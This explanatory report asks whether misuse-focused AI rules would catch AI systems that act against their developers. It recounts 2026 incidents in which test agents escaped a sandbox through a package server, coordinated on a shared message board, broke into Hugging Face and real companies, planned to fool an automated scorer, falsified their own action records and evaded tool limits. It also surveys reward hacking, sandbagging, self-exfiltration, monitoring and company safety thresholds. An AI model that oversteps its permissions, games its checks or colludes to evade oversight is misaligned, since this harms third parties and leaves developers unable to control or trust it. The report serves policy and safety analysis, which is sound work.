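# Would AI regulation designed for misuse catch AI systems that act against their developers?

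## How does misuse differ from an AI system acting against its developer?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a few companies build them. The first rules specifically for these models were voluntary safety commitments that several developers made to the White House in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws. Most of these rules aim to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or damage to critical infrastructure. An AI model can contribute to such harm in more than one way.

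Researchers commonly sort the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which arise from the way many systems and institutions interact. Misuse is when a person uses a model for a malicious purpose, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A misaligned action is something the model itself does that its developer did not intend and would have forbidden. If people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system, the result is loss of control. However, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), work on loss of control often does not define control or say exactly what people would lose.

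Policymakers wrote the early rules mainly with misuse in mind. Those rules carry over to a model that acts against its developer to the extent that the two dangers share causes, warning signs and remedies.

### Two causal chains

The route from model to harm is fairly well mapped for misuse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced it for a biological weapon. A developer builds and releases an AI tool with biological skills. A malicious person uses it to help design a pathogen, then produces and releases the pathogen, and people fall ill and die. The tool provides uplift, meaning it lets the person do more than they could without it. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a new route to a bioweapon, so the worry was that AI would make steps on the known route easier. Developers can intervene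 by limiting what the tool can do or keeping it from the wrong customers, and public-health authorities can limit the outbreak.

An AI system can act against its developer without any malicious person being involved. A developer gives a model a task, some tools and credentials, and limits on what it may do. The model runs into an obstacle and tries something outside those limits. If the surrounding computer system doesn't block the attempt, it may harm an outside company. The developer is often a victim too, since the model has disobeyed the developer's instructions and perhaps defeated its security. All of this can happen before the model is released. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

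Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for the risk that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, gets outside its limits. On each occasion, the risk equals the chance that the agent tries to get out multiplied by the chance that its environment lets it succeed, so halving either chance halves the risk. Training and instructions mostly lower the chance of trying, while isolation and narrow permissions mostly lower the chance of success.

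The formula also shows why an impossible task is hazardous. If an agent cannot finish the job within its limits and nobody caps the number of attempts, the run can end only when the agent escapes, the agent stops on its own, or a monitor cuts it off. If there is no monitor, and the agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of stopping at each attempt, half of such runs will end in escape. All of them will if the agent never stops on its own.

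Bouke audited 22 published incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13, the agent continued when it could have stopped, and six involved tasks that no agent could have completed within the permitted scope. In 20, the environment allowed the forbidden effect. That figure may overstate how often containment fails, because blocked attempts are less likely to be published. Still, it suggests that weak containment regularly contributes to these incidents, along with the model's behaviour.

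An AI system's skill at hacking matters whether a person or the system itself starts the attack. Chin did not specify whether a human or an AI system would drive cyberattacks, since an AI system could in theory carry out a whole attack without human involvement. By contrast, Chin classed CBRN risk (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) as intentional and driven by humans, and sudden loss of control as driven by an AI system. Skill with pathogens matters mainly to a person who wants a weapon, except in the most extreme loss-of-control scenarios.

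### Three grades of acting against a developer

The mildest form of misaligned action is using forbidden means to reach an assigned goal. For example, a user asks for a program that passes a set of tests, and the model alters the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The model is still working toward the user's goal, but its method is wrong and can be as serious as a break-in. The remedy is sometimes simple. Bouke cites a benchmark for coding agents on which adding an option to abort the task cut cheating from 54% to 9%.

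A model that deceives or resists its developer is a more serious problem. It might misreport what it has done, deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging), or copy itself to another machine to avoid shutdown. Such a model works against the developer's ability to notice and correct problems. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists attempted self-preservation, self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's systems) and blackmail among the behaviours seen in controlled experiments under specific circumstances.

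The most serious grade is when an AI system pursues aims that nobody assigned. The task then no longer limits the behaviour, and cancelling the task may not end it. It is hard to say how close current models are to this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments on loss of control in general, concluded that models may have some of the relevant properties and rated the overall plausibility as weak. It attributed the rating to the immaturity of evaluation science and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk.

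In practice the grades overlap. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, cites a list of propensities that could lead to loss of control. Of these, specification gaming clearly belongs with forbidden means, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, belongs with deception. But power-seeking could belong to any grade, because extra access and resources help with almost any goal, including one the developer assigned. An engineer who finds that a model has taken credentials it should not have often cannot tell which grade of problem this is.

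Another scale measures outcomes instead of behaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and proposed three degrees:

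- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and possibly very costly.
- Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from American homeland-security planning. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Because none fell below the threshold, Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control. Their examples of Deviation are a coding agent that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The Hugging Face intrusion, whose immediate consequences Booth called limited, would presumably also be a Deviation.

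This is awkward for a regulator because damage depends partly on luck and on where the model is running. A model that deceives its developer may do little harm in one setting and a great deal in another. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that contained incidents may be early warnings of worse ones.

Many rules blur the distinctions on both scales. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses one definition of loss of control for systems that operate beyond their intended scope, pursue goals other than their designers', or subvert shutdown. Read literally, it puts the overeager shopping agent in the same category as an AI takeover. The EU's code of practice refers to losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, which could be read as broadly, though Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant it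 that way. In its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research advised lawmakers to set different obligations for each degree of loss of control. It argued that treating all degrees alike risks overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

### The tools of frontier AI rules, and why misuse came first

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this logic as "if-then" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model gains an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must judge whether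 its safeguards are good enough before deploying the model or training it further.

A compute threshold is a cruder trigger, bringing a model under a rule once the number of calculations used to train it passes a set figure, such as 10^25 in the EU AI Act or 10^26 in a since-rescinded executive order from President Biden. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) thought training compute was useful as a simple first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but a weak predictor of risk. An incident-reporting duty requires the developer to tell the authorities after a specified kind of event happens.

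The people who first used these tools emphasized misuse, but nothing in the tools themselves requires that emphasis. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Biological, chemical and radiological risks came first on the list of things to look for, cyber capabilities second, and self-replication by models fourth. The promise applied to "major public releases".

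At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gave misuse by "bad actors" as its example of a risk to measure. A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they were considering chemical and biological weapons, and also the possibility that AI might evade human oversight.

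There were decent reasons for starting with misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy has three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Weapons and cyberattacks have historical precedents, whereas the Forum called autonomous behaviour "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment. Developers also borrowed their main analytical method, threat modelling, from cybersecurity and national security, where it means working out how various adversaries might use a technology. Chin objected that the term presupposes an adversary, which some AI risks lack, but conceded that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps. Without a description of those steps, it is hard to design tests for them.

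### Six assumptions

Rules with this history tend to rest on six assumptions, though few rules make all six. Later sections test these assumptions against particular frameworks and laws.

1. A human wrongdoer exists. Misuse always has one, and the law can deter or punish that person. When a model breaks into someone's network during a test, perhaps nobody intended it. It does not follow that nobody is responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argued that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect the design environment and management's decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. Bouke's figures on permissive environments give them some support. Yet a decision to test a dangerous model behind weak barriers is careless or reckless, and a rule that turns on malice will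 miss it.

2. Harm follows release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, traced this idea to product regulation, where duties begin when a product reaches the market because the risk comes from outside use. A developer that uses a model inside the company to write code or run experiments may face the risk well before any customer does. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise called for safeguards on risky uses behind closed doors.

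3. Capability is a good proxy for danger. With misuse this is sensible: some people will always have bad intentions, so the open question is what a model would enable them to do. A misaligned action also requires a propensity, a tendency of the model to act that way of its own accord. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, proof that a system can complete a task says little about when it will attempt it. Unfortunately there is no agreed propensity threshold to put in a rule. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control, or at what level, and proposed regulating the model's surroundings for now: where it runs, what tools it has and what it has permission to do.

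4. Safeguards face outward. Refusal training, content filters and customer checks stand between a model and the public. Kwon and Casper point out that employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that internal systems may also be able to change code or launch training runs. A filter on users' requests has little to act on when no user requested the action.

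5. The model does not try to influence its tests. The Singapore Consensus reports that models can now often detect when they are under test, which makes the results less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some models have learned to obscure their plans while gaming a test. Sandbagging can spoil a test of weapons knowledge too. The difficulty is worse for a test of propensity, because a model that behaves well only under observation produces the same result as a model that is safe.

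6. Harm is large and visible before a duty applies. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that incident reporting begin with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, since overly broad criteria had buried useful reports in other fields. They conceived of it mainly as a way to learn about harm after deployment. That suits misuse, which tends to leave victims outside the company. A misaligned action may do little damage, stay inside the company or go unnoticed because the model hid it. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, and Bouke notes that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI has called for similar reporting. A duty that began only at a billion dollars of damage would start close to the point where Stix and colleagues place the lower edge of Bounded loss of control, and the smaller incidents that might have given warning would go unreported.

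## What happened in the 2026 AI containment failures?

OpenAI had two months of small warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents in training had been bypassing their network limits since May, and staff had seen some of it happen. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations, first in January.

Two accounts of the OpenAI case came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR investigation was carried out by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, independent organisations that study risks from AI systems. OpenAI let the researchers into its offices to examine what the agents had written and done.

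### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could still install software through an internal package server, and they escaped through that server. They exploited software flaws, some previously unknown, and used login credentials that people had left exposed online.

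The main events, all in 2026, ran as follows:

- 8 May: During a training run, an agent with an impossible task attacks the package server to try to reach the internet, and fails.
- 12–13 May: Agents begin leaving notes for one another on the server. The notes grow into a message board.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
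- 26 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on the server.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 4–5 July: The agents' traffic knocks the server out. Responders discover the administrator-level compromise and take the server offline.
- 6–7 July: OpenAI brings up a rebuilt server with the known weaknesses blocked, then restarts its cyber evaluations.
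- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: An alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop ExploitGym.
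- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the incident publicly.

The decision of 27 June is hard to excuse, because responders already knew that agents were using the server to talk to one another and to get further into the network. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The company treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it and restarted the tests. Within a day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI now concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

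OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, either. The 19 July alert concerned a second break-in, this time to OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. A different unreleased model had picked up material that the earlier agents left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Agents then read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool.

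At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers (servers that process datasets), downloaded four private code repositories, and took production credentials and limited internal data. They went from a first foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, using an outside storage account and a cloud customer's test environment as staging points. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

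METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working in groups. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its safeguards reduced for the test. A rule whose duties begin at public release would therefore not have covered the model behind most of the agents.

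### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly alone in its sandbox. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The trouble started with tasks that agents could not do. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke described this hazard of impossible tasks.

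Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents attacked a real company, largely in the hope of learning how to evade it.

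OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions online. The investigators also found that motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 89 showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 97 in the scorer. But the investigators identified the scorer as the main reason for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' work for roughly 30%. This affects how to classify the incident, because an agent that studies how to deceive the scorer has gone further than one that copies an answer.

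The agents often knew that they were out of bounds. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons, that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Investigators checked a sample of transcripts for this and found no agent that thought the hack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

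Agents also gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Some coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective."

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. The falsifications METR found were obvious tests of the method. In the cases it saw, the agents meant to trick the automated scorer, not human staff.

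The end of the attack is partly unexplained. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Activity had dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### What they agreed not to examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, nearly all about what the agents did and why. They chose to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators also did not study how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

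OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the warnings in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The questions did not cover how OpenAI handled the alert of 27 June, although it fell within the period, so the only public account of that handling comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

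A larger weakness is how the three investigators read the evidence. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators had no time to inspect carefully.

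### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found when it searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations the same day and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July, but had still not reached one of them when it went public on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the incidents.

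In all three tests, Anthropic's model, Claude, had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Across four runs it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
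- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

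The first search had missed a set of transcripts. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then ran a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic also engaged METR to investigate on broader terms than OpenAI had granted, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

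More cases followed a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

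Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude submitted a made-up witness report through the police tip form. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

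### How serious was the misbehaviour?

On the three grades of acting against a developer, most of these cases sit at the bottom, with forbidden means to an assigned goal.

| Case | Closest grade | Signs of something worse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Forbidden means, shading into deception | Attempts to fool the scorer and falsify records; sacrifices for the group |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Forbidden means | Explanations that may not have matched its internal state |
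| Claude Opus 4.7 | Forbidden means | Carried on after recognising a real company |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Forbidden means, on a preliminary assessment | None reported so far |
| Anthropic's research model | Forbidden means | None reported; it stopped by itself |
| Actions disclosed in October | Forbidden means | Dodging the limits of its own web tool |

The word "forbidden" fits Claude's break-ins only loosely. The prompts did not say which systems were in bounds, so Claude broke a limit that Anthropic had assumed but not written down. The false tip was addressed to the police, not to Anthropic, so it does not count as deceiving the developer.

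The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. Developers learn what a model can do partly from test scores, so a plan to corrupt the scorer and the records is a plan to deceive the developer. But the agents described their schemes openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, so the case is a weak example of the second grade. The agents' willingness to fail their own tasks to help others could even suggest the third grade, an aim that nobody had assigned. However, the group was still trying to get a passing score on OpenAI's test, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings. Neither report shows any sign of an aim beyond the test.

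### Misaligned models or badly built sandboxes?

The companies at first favored a reassuring explanation. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that everything was simulated and Claude had believed it. OpenAI uses the word "misaligned", but to describe "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

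There is good evidence that better safeguards around the models would have prevented much of the harm. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The companies designed these tests themselves, knowing what to look for, but it is plausible that such safeguards would have reduced the harm.

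The behaviour began before the July sandbox. When OpenAI reviewed the models' training, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. One agent took control of its machine just to give a social media post the required timestamp, and received a reward for it.

Anthropic changed its mind in its September assessment, for which it replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points while making it clearer that the internet was real. The model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also regretted having inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements about them. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about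 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those models were in fact in a simulation, and said so before acting, so the figures are an uncertain guide to real conditions.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

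Misalignment and poor containment can both explain the same incident, since an escape requires both an attempt and an opening, but their relative importance differs between the companies. Anthropic left a way out of the test environment and did not tell Claude to stay within it. Poor containment therefore explains a good deal, although it does not excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing to act against a company it knew was real. OpenAI's agents had explicit limits, noted that they were exceeding them and broke through a real barrier. Misalignment better describes their behavior, and the weak sandbox explains how far they got.

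The safeguards on commercial products would probably have stopped these attacks, but this is only partly comforting. Both companies switch them off for testing because a test with the filters on would not show what the model can do. They will have to do so again for the next model, which will probably be better at escaping. Anthropic has since put a different kind of safeguard inside the test itself. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

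## What thresholds do company safety frameworks set for loss of control?

Most large AI developers have a threshold that could apply to a model's own conduct. It is usually vaguer than their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and in several frameworks it measures how good the model is at AI research.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company frameworks, a kind of document that METR proposed in 2023. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some cover a model that can copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running, or one that pretends to share its developer's goals.

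### Seven frameworks side by side

The first two rows of the table come from the companies' own documents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025 and appears to be the latest published version, although OpenAI is rewriting it. The other rows describe the frameworks as METR found them in December 2025, and those companies may have changed them since. "Covered" means METR lists the danger among those a framework addresses.

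| Company and text | CBRN threshold | Cyber threshold | Autonomy, AI research or misalignment | What crossing a threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, or replaces the rare experts needed for novel ones | None | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Maintain weapons safeguards; publish risk analyses; delay development only under set conditions |
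| OpenAI, version 2 | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create novel ones, or completes the work without people | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Critical: finds unknown flaws in many critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | AI self-improvement, at High and Critical levels; other kinds of autonomy have no level | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: halt development until suitable standards exist |
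| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Covered | Separate levels for machine-learning research and for misalignment | Mitigations; conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Meta | Several scenarios, from small low-skilled groups to well-resourced experts | Covered | None | Stop development if the company cannot mitigate a critical risk |
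| Microsoft | Four levels, graded by the skill of the person helped | Covered | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Mitigations; conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Amazon | Model may guide malicious actors in developing weapons | Covered | Automated AI research | Safeguards; conditions for halting deployment only |
| xAI | Covered, as malicious use | Covered, as malicious use | Loss of control | Conditions for halting deployment only |

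All seven companies except Meta covered autonomy, AI research or misalignment in some form. Under Meta's framework, a model's escape from a test would matter only to the extent that the model had shown a skill that could bring about a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack.

METR listed cyber operations among the dangers in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 has no cyber threshold. When Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, its policy had no cyber threshold for them to reach.

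The last column matters for containment failures because a company can comply with a rule that halts only deployment and still keep testing the model causing the problem. According to METR, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

### What takes the place of the malicious actor

Misuse thresholds typically specify whom the model helps, how much, and compared with what. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's levels depend on whether the model helps a PhD-level expert, someone with a moderate scientific education, or a person with little skill. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. These thresholds leave room for judgment, but an evaluator can work out from them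 whom to recruit for a trial and what to compare the participants with.

When a model acts against its developer, it isn't helping a user do harm, so companies have had to measure something other than how much help it gives. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a single category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2 split that category. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", with High and Critical levels. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", which have no levels and also include sandbagging and "undermining safeguards". The Research Categories cover nearly all the ways a model could act against its developer.

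OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what existing tools allow, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not mature enough for it to track those dangers. The criteria are coherent, but they make loss of control much less likely to be tracked because it is hard to measure. A danger that nobody can measure well gets no threshold, so no level of that danger requires the company to halt.

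Research Categories can still affect how OpenAI handles a model. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, for example, the proposed response is to find a way around it or assume a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. If a model tends to undermine its safeguards and also has High or Critical ability in a tracked category, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must remain convincing despite that tendency. But OpenAI lists these as potential responses, and the second applies only if the model is already dangerous in another field.

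A second OpenAI document goes further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, has three tiers for loss of control:

- Tier 1: the model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
- Tier 2: it can do complex work about as well as an expert and can "reliably evade detection", even by monitors that read its chain of thought.
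- Tier 3: it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI says that these tiers, except for the part on self-improvement, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". It gives no such warning about its tiers for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July do not fit well into any tier. They decided without prompting to deceive an automated scorer, which goes beyond Tier 1. But they set out their plans openly in their reasoning, so they did not show the stealth that Tier 2 requires. The tiers largely measure how well a model can hide, and these agents did their damage with little effort to hide from people. The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model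 will circumvent oversight.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" is the most developed in the two companies' own texts. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this is currently most likely inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about its own safety.

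This threshold differs in kind from an uplift threshold because it depends on where the model is and what it can access, as well as on its skill. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. Stix and colleagues similarly proposed regulating a model's surroundings. However, the threshold would not have covered Claude's break-ins. Claude had been told its targets were fictional, nobody relied on its work in those tests, and the harm fell far short of a step towards global catastrophe.

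Crossing this threshold mainly obliges Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk. The policy also recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry, a "strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

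Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes such an argument. Anthropic bases its case on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An argument of this kind can include evidence that no single score would capture, such as a break-in. But it gives outsiders who disagree no threshold that they could say Anthropic has crossed.

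### AI research as a stand-in

Five of the seven companies covered AI's ability to do AI research, more than covered misalignment by name. There are two reasons to treat this ability as a warning sign of loss of control. The first, raised by OpenAI, is that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, new abilities might appear faster than the company's oversight can cope with, which could endanger "human control of the AI system itself". The second is that a model that does a laboratory's research works among the systems that train and test the next model.

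A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

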